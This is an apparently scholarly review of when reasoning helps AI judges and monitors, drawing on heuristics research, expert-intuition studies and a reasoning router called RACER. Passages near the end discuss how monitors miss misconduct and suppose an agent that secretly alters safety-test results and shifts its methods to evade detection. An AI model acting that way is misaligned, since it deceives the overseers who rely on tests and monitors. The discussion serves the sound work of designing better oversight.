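Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested one possible explanation for the letter-string results, which is that reasoning generally interferes with the statistical patterns a model has learned. If so, reasoning should also weaken learned stereotypes. They gave models lists of words on topics such as careers and families, and asked them to pair each word with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. A score of 1 means every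 pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

Thinking reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18, but it barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. The researchers then used words without social meaning, such as "restore", which tends to appear in positive contexts, and "cause", which tends to appear in negative ones. Thinking didn't significantly change these associations in any model. So reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that it may instead bring out values that developers trained into some of the models, but they couldn't test this.

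In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B had to decide whether strings were palindromes, meaning that they read the same in both directions. Thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt contained four. With four examples, thinking reduced the number of palindromes the model recognized from 363 to 309 out of 400, and prevented only one false alarm. This fits the idea that reasoning interferes with learning from examples, but it is one model on one task. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on palindromes and three other easy letter tasks.

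*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains questions about everyday situations, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an office across the street. Thinking raised the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 3 points each. It also lowered some of the 20 category scores, by up to 26.7 points. But each category has only five questions, so a single question is worth 20 points, and these drops are weak evidence that thinking hurts on any particular kind of question.

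### Reaching the right answer and then leaving it

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, checked whether models had the right answer partway through their reasoning, which comparing final answers with and without reasoning can't show. They stopped the reasoning after every step and forced the model to answer. If any of these answers was right but the final one was wrong, they counted the case as harmful overthinking.

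| Model and test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA (science) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 25.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 33.3% |

Reasoning still helped a great deal overall. But Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% on GPQA (55.8 + 22.1) if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

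No real system could do this, because stopping there requires knowing the correct answer. The figures also overstate how often the models had really solved the problem. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that considers each in turn may give the right one at some point by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. In a separate test with images, the problem was also more common when models had to write their own answer (24%) than when they chose from a list (11%).

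Another AI model sorted the failures on the image tests by cause, and attributed most to misreading the image or faulty logic and few to arithmetic. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched its answer to herring, although herring would increase according to its own explanation.

An answer that stays the same for several steps is not a reliable sign that a model should stop reasoning. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image models after five steps with the same answer, the reasoning became about half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% and the share of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

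### Which of these tasks resemble judging?

The vehicle task resembles moderation that has to follow past decisions. If a service has ruled that a security company may post code that is normally forbidden, a monitor that reasons from the general rule might still flag the company's next post, even with the ruling in its input. Telling the monitor to look for a matching decision before it reasons about the rule might help, as the license-plate prompt did, but Liu and colleagues tested the idea only on vehicles.

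The letter-string task resembles judging from examples without written criteria, such as deciding whether a new article fits a magazine's style after seeing a few accepted ones. A judge that reasons may invent a criterion, as GPT-4o did with the seven letters. Face matching and tilting glasses have little in common with most judging of text, and an ordinary program can check palindromes.

The meaning of "some" matters when a monitor has to work out what a user has allowed. If a user tells an agent to delete some old files, a literal reading doesn't rule out deleting all of them. Kou and colleagues asked about speakers' beliefs, not permissions, so it isn't clear whether monitors read permissions this literally.

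Part of a hallucination detector's job is to check whether two statements contradict each other. On that task, reasoning helped some models a lot and slightly hurt others. The apartment task is the closest to ordinary grading, because the model has to weigh many stated features and pick the best option. It also varies how close the options are, which tests whether reasoning makes small differences harder to see. When the best apartment was only slightly better than the next, reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 50% to 62% and Claude 3 Opus's from 35% to 50%, while GPT-4o's went from 47% to 45%.

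## Simple decision rules that beat fuller analysis

The apartment task rewards weighing every feature. But since the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have argued that weighing everything can make a judgment worse, even when the information takes no effort to get and there is plenty of time. They study when heuristics, which are decision rules that deliberately ignore some of the available information, beat fuller analysis.

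Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, claim that beyond some point, more information or computation lowers accuracy, regardless of the effort involved. They call this less-is-more, though they don't claim that people always do better with less information. Psychologists had mostly treated heuristics as a source of error, or as a way to save effort by sacrificing some accuracy.

### Take-the-best

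The best-known of these rules is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) introduced in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. The rule uses cues to predict which of two things ranks higher on some measure. Each cue has a value of 1 or 0, and 1 indicates the higher rank.

1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two things differ.
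3. Choose the one with the 1. If no cue separates them, guess.

A cue's validity is the share of correct predictions it makes when used alone, counting only the pairs on which it differs:

validity = right predictions / (right predictions + wrong predictions)

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives 1980s data on homelessness in American cities. The table shows the three most valid cues for two of the cities.

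| Cue, from most to least valid | Chicago | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Has rent control | 0 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 0 | 1 |

Rent control has a validity of 0.90, but neither city has it, so the search moves on. Chicago has fewer vacant homes, so the rule picks Chicago as the city with the higher homelessness rate and stops before using the climate cue, which favors New Orleans. The choice is correct, since Chicago had 6,618 homeless people per million and New Orleans had 2,671.

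The rule gets Chicago and New York wrong. New York had rent control and Chicago didn't, so the rule stops at the first cue and picks New York, even though New York had the lower rate of homelessness, at 5,024 people per million. Using all six cues would not have helped, because New York scores 1 on five of them and Chicago on only four.

### The contest across 20 data sets

In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets, including house prices, professors' salaries, ozone levels and school dropout rates. The sets contained between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. They mainly compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. Regression chooses the weights that best fit the known data, taking into account how the cues overlap.

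Each method learned from half of the objects and then made predictions about the other half. *Fast and frugal heuristics in sports* (Bennis and Pachur, 2006) reports the averages.

| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Take-the-best predicted new data better than regression did, even though regression fitted the known data better. A third method, tallying, which counts the cues favoring each side without weighting them, got 69% of the new cases right, also more than regression.

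The three-point lead is small, but when Gigerenzer's team asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

A Bayesian network was a stronger competitor than regression. It estimates the important dependencies between cues and took days to compute. On the same 20 problems, it predicted slightly better than take-the-best, by up to three points on average. In another test, predicting which of two German cities is larger, take-the-best beat several machine-learning methods of the time, including decision trees, however many cities they learned from.

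### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method trained on different small samples can make different predictions. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. Variance measures how much the predictions scatter. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

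Suppose the true value is 10. One method predicts 8 whatever sample it sees, so its bias is −2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error, leaving out noise, is 4. Another predicts 7 after half of the samples and 13 after the other half. Its predictions average 10, so it has no bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9, which makes it less accurate than the biased method.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomial curves to random samples of 30 observations. Curves of a higher degree, which can bend more often, always fitted the sample better. But curves of degree 4 were best at predicting temperatures outside the sample, and both simpler and more complicated curves did worse. The more complicated curves followed random variation in the sample, a problem called overfitting.

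Take-the-best learns only which way each cue points and how to order the cues, and it ignores how they overlap. To test whether this matters, researchers changed the rule so that it recalculated each cue's validity after accounting for the cues before it. The new order fit known data better, but its predictions on the German cities were about as poor as those of the more complicated methods.

Ignoring the overlap can also reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial worlds in which take-the-best had no bias. It beat the more careful version in one and lost to it in the other, and variance explained nearly all of the difference in both worlds. Simple rules tend to do best when data are scarce or noisy, because variance is then the main source of error.

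### Handball players and their first idea

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) reports an experiment that is the closest human parallel to a judge that keeps thinking of new considerations. The experimenters showed handball players video of a match, froze it and asked what the player with the ball should do. Each participant gave the first option that came to mind, listed others, then chose the best from the whole list. Experts later rated the options.

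According to Bennis and Pachur, the experts judged far fewer of the later options appropriate. The players kept their first option about 60% of the time, and would have done better overall by always keeping it. Johnson and Raab think experience links familiar situations to good moves, so good moves come to mind first. Players then think of further options by their similarity to the first, and these tend to be worse.

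This depends on the player having learned good first options. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022) ran a similar test with 34 chess players, some of them grandmasters, and found that the quality of their moves fell from the first idea to the second and third. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 92 mostly weaker players, who had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to settle on the best.

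The weaker players' first moves were not significantly better than their later ones, and these players kept their first move only 37% of the time. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first idea becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill. They also say that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but time seems to have helped, since experts gave the players' moves an average rating of 2.93 without time pressure and 2.32 with it.

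AI models don't reliably have good first ideas either. In tests by Caldarella and colleagues, Qwen3 sometimes reached the right answer and then abandoned it, as the handball players did. But reasoning improved its results overall, so always taking its first answer would have been much worse.

### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but dispute the reason. They argue that ordinary regression does badly because it gives a small sample too much weight, and that reducing this weight is a better remedy than ignoring information, which is never best in itself.

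Ridge regression is an established way to do this. Ordinary regression chooses the cue weights that give the smallest squared error on the known data. Ridge regression instead minimizes

squared error + θ · (sum of the squared weights)

The second term penalizes large weights, and θ sets the size of the penalty. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ makes the weights depend less on random variation in the sample but adds some bias. The penalty acts as a prior (an expectation held before seeing the data) that the weights are small.

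Parpart and colleagues built a regression model that is given the direction of each cue in advance. As its prior gets stronger, the data have less influence on the cues' relative weights. At infinite strength, every cue counts equally, which is tallying. In a second model, the prior reduces only the influence of overlap between cues, and at infinite strength the model makes the same choices as take-the-best. Each model therefore ranges from a form of regression to a heuristic as its prior gets stronger.

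They ran both models on the 20 data sets from the original contest. In every set, the best predictions came from a prior of intermediate strength, which used all the information but gave some of it less weight. In their reanalysis of the house-price data, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but regression won after 100.

Winning every comparison is a little less impressive than it sounds. Parpart and colleagues tried many strengths and compared their accuracy on the test cases, whereas someone making real predictions has to choose a strength before knowing the answers. Strengths close to either end also behave almost like the methods at the ends, so the best intermediate strength was unlikely to lose by much, and the size of its lead matters more than the number of wins.

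Gigerenzer and Brighton had already accepted part of the argument. They mention that ridge regression often beats unbiased methods because it lowers variance by allowing some bias. The two sides therefore agree on much of the statistics, but disagree about whether the success of heuristics shows that ignoring information is an advantage or only that regression was using it badly.

Other researchers had described take-the-best as a special case of a more general model. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022) reply in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* that almost any model is a special case of something, and that a general model is progress only if it is specific enough. This reply has little force against the similar argument by Parpart and colleagues, whose models are fully specified and make testable predictions.

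They also report a better argument for take-the-best, which is that it often has to make the same choice as a weighted sum of the cues. The two must agree whenever one option is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. The two must also agree when each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, because the later cues can never overturn an earlier one. In half of 51 real data sets, more than 90% of the decisions met one of these conditions or a related one. In those data sets, careful weighting can improve only the few remaining decisions, so someone who needs a quick or easily explained answer loses little by using the simple rule.

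On balance, Parpart and colleagues make the stronger case about accuracy. A simple rule can beat a full analysis that fits a small sample too closely, but a full analysis that properly accounts for the sample's size will usually do at least as well as the rule.

### Fewer cues or fewer steps?

An AI judge that gives its verdict without written reasoning has still read the whole item and can combine many of its features in a single pass. In that respect, it is closer to regression than to take-the-best, which is simple because it uses few cues. Comparing direct verdicts with chain of thought is therefore different from comparing a simple heuristic with fuller analysis.

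Reasoning can even reduce the number of cues a model uses. In the vehicle task, reasoning led GPT-4o to rely on the climate rule, a single cue that was not the best one. The students who gave reasons for liking a jam may have done something similar.

People can also apply a heuristic deliberately, one step at a time, so a rule that needs little information can still take several steps. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* describes an experiment in which participants predicted which of two countries would have the higher economic output the following year. The researchers told some to use take-the-best and others tallying. In one example, the first two cues didn't separate the countries, so anyone using take-the-best had to check and reject both before using the third to decide.

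An AI judge could follow such a rule in its chain of thought. Its prompt might list the criteria in order of importance, with an instruction to stop at the first one that clearly separates the two answers. The vehicle experiment is some evidence that this could work, because the instructions that fixed GPT-4o's mistakes let it keep reasoning but gave it a good order in which to search.

### Where the comparison with AI judges holds

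The parallel is strongest when reasoning brings in irrelevant considerations, as in the medical question about tuning forks. Regression on a small sample can give weight to a useless cue that happened to fit the known cases. A judge that writes down an irrelevant point can likewise give it weight in the verdict. In both cases, the added weight does harm when it changes a decision that would otherwise have been right.

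Regression does badly in the contest because it has to estimate its weights from a few cases. A trained judge, though, doesn't relearn its weights for each item, so extra reasoning can't make it overfit in the same sense. The statistical explanation applies more directly when a judge has to work out a standard from a few examples in its prompt.

Reasoning does add another kind of variance, because a judge can write different chains for the same item and reach different verdicts. If the chains were independent, averaging eight of them would cut this variance to an eighth and leave the bias unchanged. On web searches, Jedidi and colleagues' reasoning reranker trailed the model trained without reasoning by 5 points, and averaging eight chains recovered only 1.8 of them. Ranking scores don't follow the error formula exactly, but this suggests random differences between chains caused less than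 half of the loss.

The objection by Parpart and colleagues applies better to AI evaluators and monitors than the original less-is-more claim does. If reasoning contains both useful and misleading material, giving it less weight may work better than discarding it. Chegini and colleagues did this by averaging the scores with and without reasoning, which worked well for hallucination detectors but helped little on safety.

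The case for simple rules is weakest when a judge must check something with a definite answer. The contests involved uncertain predictions, where several imperfect cues pointed to the same outcome. A judge looking for an error in a mathematical solution can't replace the calculation with a cue such as the solution's length or tone. Scarce data are also less of a problem for a judge trained on many labeled examples. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer accept that finely tuned processes tend to develop in stable settings with plenty of opportunity to learn.

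Simple rules also give coarse answers, which is a problem for monitors. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer describe fast-and-frugal trees, a relative of take-the-best in which the user answers a few questions in order and can stop with a verdict after any of them. One such tree describes how magistrates in London decide on bail. They refuse bail or impose conditions if the answer to any of three questions is unfavorable, and otherwise grant it unconditionally.

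A monitor could use the same structure to flag an agent's command. Making the early questions end in "flag" catches more harmful commands but raises more false alarms, and making them end in "allow" does the reverse. But three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order give only four possible trees, and so only four trade-offs between recall and false positives. If the tree that flags the fewest commands still flags 3% of harmless ones, the operator can't reach 1% without changing the questions.

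## When expert intuition can be trusted

Experienced people often judge quickly by recognizing a situation and seeing at once what to do, instead of applying a simple rule such as take-the-best. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when this kind of intuition deserves trust. Klein had spent his career studying experts whose quick decisions were impressively good, while Kahneman had spent his studying quick judgments that went wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree about a lot, but after several years of work they found that they mostly agreed.

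### Fire commanders and clinical psychologists

In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make good decisions without time to compare many options. Most commanders thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed that they compared two. The commanders recognized the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, and then made a short, deliberate check by imagining carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan or moved on to the next most plausible one.

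Experts often can't explain what they have recognized. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but they had trouble saying how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

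Kahneman's tradition goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. A review of 136 studies, published in 2000, was less one-sided. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the rest showed no difference.

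Clinicians did worse partly because they were inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Goldberg had 29 clinicians read personality test results and judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, estimating how much weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used no knowledge beyond the clinician's own, but it applied the same weights every time.

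### Valid cues and enough practice

Kahneman and Klein adopt a definition from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who described intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory that supplies the answer. This implies two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain valid cues, which are observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

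Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have as many years of practice but can learn little from them, because if public information could reliably predict that a stock would rise, its price would already be higher. Long-term political forecasting has a similar problem. In a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

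An environment can have valid cues and still be uncertain. For example, good poker players lose many hands, but practice teaches them to make better bets.

When cues are weak, formulas tend to predict better than people because formulas use the cues consistently, though their predictions are still often wrong. Meehl's comparison therefore shows that clinicians were worse than formulas at a hard kind of prediction. They may still be competent at other parts of their work.

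Researchers also formed opposite views of experts partly because they studied different jobs. Shanteau (1992) pointed out in *Competence in experts* that decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive researchers had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. Shanteau sorted occupations by how well experienced people performed in them.

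| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

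Shanteau linked good performance to predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and material that doesn't change. A grain inspector has most of these advantages, while an admissions officer has few and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt certain he could tell how each one would perform, but results from the training school showed the assessments had almost no predictive value. He felt just as certain after learning this, and he called such unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity.

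Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends much more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same point can make someone very sure. People also can't tell whether an intuition came from skill or from a shortcut. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, but between 50% and 90% of students, depending on the university, got it wrong, even though checking the answer takes only a moment.

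This makes confidence unreliable, though it can still be informative. In the line-up experiments described earlier, highly confident witnesses were usually right. Because a person can feel equally sure with or without skill, Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning it.

Experts can also be skilled at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to tell whether a company will do well but not whether its stock is underpriced. Success at one task can make the analyst overconfident about the other.

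Some experts recognize where their skill ends. Weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer direct consequences for mistakes, often decline to judge matters outside their field. Good doctors sometimes notice that a patient's symptoms don't fit any familiar illness and begin to search deliberately for the diagnosis.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls a learning environment "kind" if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading.

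The standard example is a doctor in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was known for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues, predicted that they would develop it, and was always right. But he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Every new case seemed to confirm his method, so more practice could only have made him more confident in it.

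*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) later described the problem as a mismatch between where people learn and where they use what they learned. Random differences between the two settings make predictions less precise, but the environment is still kind. Systematic differences make it wicked, and then seeing more cases might not help.

Careful analysis can also go wrong. According to Hogarth, people who analyze a problem may not know the right method or may misapply it, and mistakes become more likely as the analysis gets more complicated. These mistakes can also be enormous. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects to pay about $100 for groceries and is told the bill is $2,376.53 because the clerk misplaced a decimal point. The shopper's estimate is rough, but it is good enough to expose the error.

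### Chess players' first and final moves

Chess is close to an ideal environment for intuition because it has stable patterns, clear results and players with decades of practice. If experts can do without deliberation anywhere, it should be in chess. In 2012, Moxley and colleagues tested this by giving players up to five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. A computer rated the first move each player mentioned and their final choice.

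Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report how often players stayed with their first move.

| Players | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger (average rating 2194) | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker (average rating 1836) | 50% | 25% |

Both groups' final moves were better than their first ones, especially in difficult positions. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in difficult positions they changed their minds about as often as weaker players did, and benefited from doing so.

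But the first moves were probably not pure intuition. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues point out in *Intuition in chess* (2023) that players usually spend time orienting themselves before they propose a move. In two other studies, this took an average of 2.3 and 3.1 minutes. Moxley and colleagues may therefore have compared some thought with more thought, as several of the AI experiments did.

Chassy and colleagues tested intuition more directly. They showed 63 strong chess players, including some of the best in the world, each position for only five seconds and asked which side was ahead and by how much. Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in the players' errors, so much of a world-class player's advantage over an ordinary master appears within seconds. But players at every level judged simple positions more accurately than complex ones.

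Vidulich and Tsang compared 20 grandmasters' games at an average of 3 minutes a move with their games against the same opponents at 7.5 seconds a move. The average loss per move, measured against a computer's choice, rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, and 18 of the 20 players did worse at the faster speed. Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition can't be the primary basis of expertise. Their data show that even the best players need time to think, but not whether intuition or deliberation matters more. In an earlier study they cite, rankings from five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in players' rankings at slower chess.

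In their second study, of world championship games, slow moves generally had larger expected errors than fast ones, except just before a deadline. The extra thinking probably didn't cause the errors, since the champions moved quickly when the right move was clear and spent their time on difficult positions. The same pattern would appear in an AI service that reasons only about hard items, and its operators could wrongly conclude that reasoning was causing the mistakes. A fair comparison has to use the same items with and without reasoning.

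Expertise makes a first impression more valuable, but it also seems to make further thought more productive on hard cases. *When should I trust my gut?*, a 2012 paper on basketball and on authenticating designer handbags, reports that intuition did better relative to analysis when people had more expertise. *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making* (2010) reports that experienced doctors made better decisions about complex cases after consciously thinking about them.

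### What an AI judge had the chance to learn

The two conditions can also be applied to an AI judge that answers directly, though this is an inference from research on people, and the AI experiments described earlier test it only indirectly. The closest equivalent of practice with feedback is training on labeled examples. The value of a direct verdict should therefore depend on what the judge learned from the labels, whether the labels were correct, and whether the items it now sees resemble its training examples.

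The first condition for trusting intuition is that the item being judged contains the cues that settle the question. The wording of a threat usually contains them. But if an agent deletes a file and the record doesn't show whether the user wanted this, neither training on similar records nor longer reasoning will let a monitor tell reliably.

Wrong labels matter most when the errors are consistent. If the errors are scattered, a judge can still learn the general pattern, which may be why corrupted labels did little harm to Na's encoder. But if the people labeling pairs of answers usually prefer the longer one, the judge will learn to reward length, and it will score well on a test set labeled by the same people. As with the typhoid doctor, the test seems to confirm a faulty method.

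Hogarth and colleagues illustrate systematic mismatches with a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates. Each mismatch has a plausible counterpart in AI monitoring.

| Mismatch | The hiring manager | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Some cases never appear in learning | Low scorers are not hired, so the manager never sees how they would have done | Reviewers label only flagged messages, so the monitor never learns from those it missed |
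| The mix of cases changes | The best candidates stop applying | Careless attackers give up, leaving only the careful ones |
| The decision affects the outcome | New hires get excellent mentors, so the test looks better than it is | Reviewers see the monitor's verdict first and tend to agree with it |
| The cue has nothing to do with the outcome | The manager judges by appearance | The judge rewards a confident tone |

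If a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful messages and reviewers check only what it flagged, the new training data will include the 60 it can already detect and none of the 40 it missed. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages would reveal some of the harmful ones it missed.

Some earlier results fit the idea that familiarity makes direct judgment better. Training with reasoning helped Sreedhar and colleagues' detectors more on unfamiliar policies than on standard benchmarks, and reasoning helped Liu, Yu and colleagues' judges less after training than before. Dong and colleagues' results with changing rules were less clear. None of these experiments varied label quality and item familiarity separately. A direct test would vary each separately and compare verdicts given with and without reasoning in each condition.

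AI judges also seem to have fractionated expertise. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was reliable on easy chat comparisons but not on hard ones. A developer who knows only the judge's average score could easily trust it on items where it is unreliable.

A human expert's quick judgment of the same case can change from one day to the next, while a fixed model whose score is computed directly from its label probabilities gives nearly the same score each time. In this respect, a judge trained on human labels resembles Goldberg's formulas more than the clinicians. It may be more consistent than the people who labeled its examples, and so more accurate, while still sharing their biases. Direct scores could therefore be useful even where cues are weak and a human expert's intuition would deserve little trust, though their accuracy would be limited.

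An AI judge's confidence is also easier to check than a person's. A developer can collect the items the judge scored near 0.9 and count how many were harmful. But the result applies only to items like those checked. After a chain of thought, a high score may reflect little more than coherent reasoning, much as people feel sure of a story because it is consistent.

### Routine moderation and rare misconduct

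Routine moderation can meet both conditions. A large service receives the same kinds of insults, threats and spam every day, the evidence is mostly in the text, and reviewers can label many thousands of examples. Training on these labels gives a detector something like the grain inspector's experience. The advantage fades as slang and tactics change, so the service needs fresh labels to keep it.

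Rare or novel misconduct by an AI agent is different. Suppose an agent secretly alters the results of a safety test in a way no one has seen before. Each command may look like ordinary work, so the monitor has no learned cue to rely on. An agent trying to avoid detection may also change its methods, which would make any cue less stable.

Examples to practice on are just as scarce. If one action in 100,000 is serious misconduct, a million randomly chosen actions will contain only about ten examples. Reviewers may mislabel some of those as harmless, and any misconduct that an agent successfully hides will also be labeled harmless in the training data. Because neither condition is met, a confident direct verdict that nothing is wrong should carry little weight.

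Developers can create artificial examples, as Apollo did by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions. Simulation can help people too. Hogarth and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had experienced simulated outcomes judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people typically get wrong. But artificial misconduct prepares a monitor only for what its designers thought of, and real misconduct may look different.

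Reasoning may have an advantage here because it doesn't depend on having seen a similar case. A monitor can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did, and find that no part of the request called for changing the test results. But it still needs the relevant facts and has to reason correctly from them. When Anthropic's coding monitor missed a dangerous action, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to. When conditions are poor for intuition, it makes sense to look for another method, but step-by-step reasoning isn't guaranteed to work.

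## Dividing oversight effort between quick and slow judgment

When reasoning helps on some items and hurts or does nothing on others, an operator has to decide which items should get it. Reasoning is worth buying on an item when the errors it would correct outweigh the errors it would add, plus its cost:

V · (p_fix − p_spoil) > c

Here p_fix is the chance that reasoning turns a wrong quick verdict into a right one, and p_spoil is the chance that it does the reverse. V is the value of a right verdict, and c is the extra cost. For any group of items, p_fix − p_spoil equals the slow judge's accuracy minus the quick judge's, so an operator can estimate this difference by running both judges on the same test items.

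### What a router gains and loses

Suppose a service has 1,000 easy items and 200 hard ones to judge. The quick judge is right on 95% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, and the slow judge is right on 93% and 80%. A slow verdict costs six times as much as a quick one, about the ratio Zhang and colleagues measured for their 4-billion-parameter judge. A router is a program that chooses which judge to use for each item.

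| Policy | Right verdicts | Items judged slowly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 1,070 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Always slow | 1,090 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| Perfect routing | 1,110 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Router mislabels 10% of each group | 1,104 | 280 | 2,600 |
| Router mislabels 30% of each group | 1,092 | 440 | 3,400 |
| Coin toss | 1,080 | 600 | 4,200 |

Sending an easy item to the slow judge loses 0.02 correct verdicts on average, and sending a hard item to the quick judge loses 0.20. If the router mislabels a share p of the easy items and a share q of the hard ones, the total number of correct verdicts is 1,110 − 20p − 40q. A router that mislabels more than a third of each group therefore produces fewer correct verdicts than sending every item to the slow judge, though it still uses much less compute.

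This assumes that the mislabeled items are typical of their group. The hard items that a router mislabels as easy may also be the ones the quick judge is more likely to get wrong. If the quick judge is right on only 40% of those, each one reduces the number of correct verdicts by an average of 0.40 instead of 0.20.

The example also overstates the benefit of routing, because its slow judge loses two points on easy items, whereas the Qwen3 judges described earlier lost almost nothing on easy chat or gained slightly. If the slow judge also got 95% of the easy items right, reasoning on every item would score 1,110, the same as perfect routing, so the router would save money without improving accuracy.

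### How RACER spends a budget

Zhang and colleagues built RACER, a router that chooses whether to turn on reasoning for judges that compare two answers. They ran Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning on 40,000 labeled pairs, half of them from mathematics and coding, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router is a small neural network that takes an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes the question and both answers) and outputs the probability of turning reasoning on.

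The method trains the router to maximize average accuracy while keeping average token use within a budget C. A budget of 4 allows four times as many tokens on average as judging everything without reasoning. To enforce the budget, the method penalizes token use and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. For any given penalty size, the router favors reasoning where the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the penalty for the extra tokens, which is the rule at the start of this section.

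A router trained on last month's items may overspend or choose badly when the mix of items changes. RACER therefore trains for the worst case among all mixes that are within a set distance of the training data. In practice, this means giving more weight to the examples that the router currently handles badly. For accuracy, an example's weight is proportional to

exp((r̄ − r) / τ)

where r is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average, and τ controls how pessimistic the training is. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one, and with τ = 0.5 it counts 7.4 times as much. A similar formula gives expensive examples more weight when the method checks the budget.

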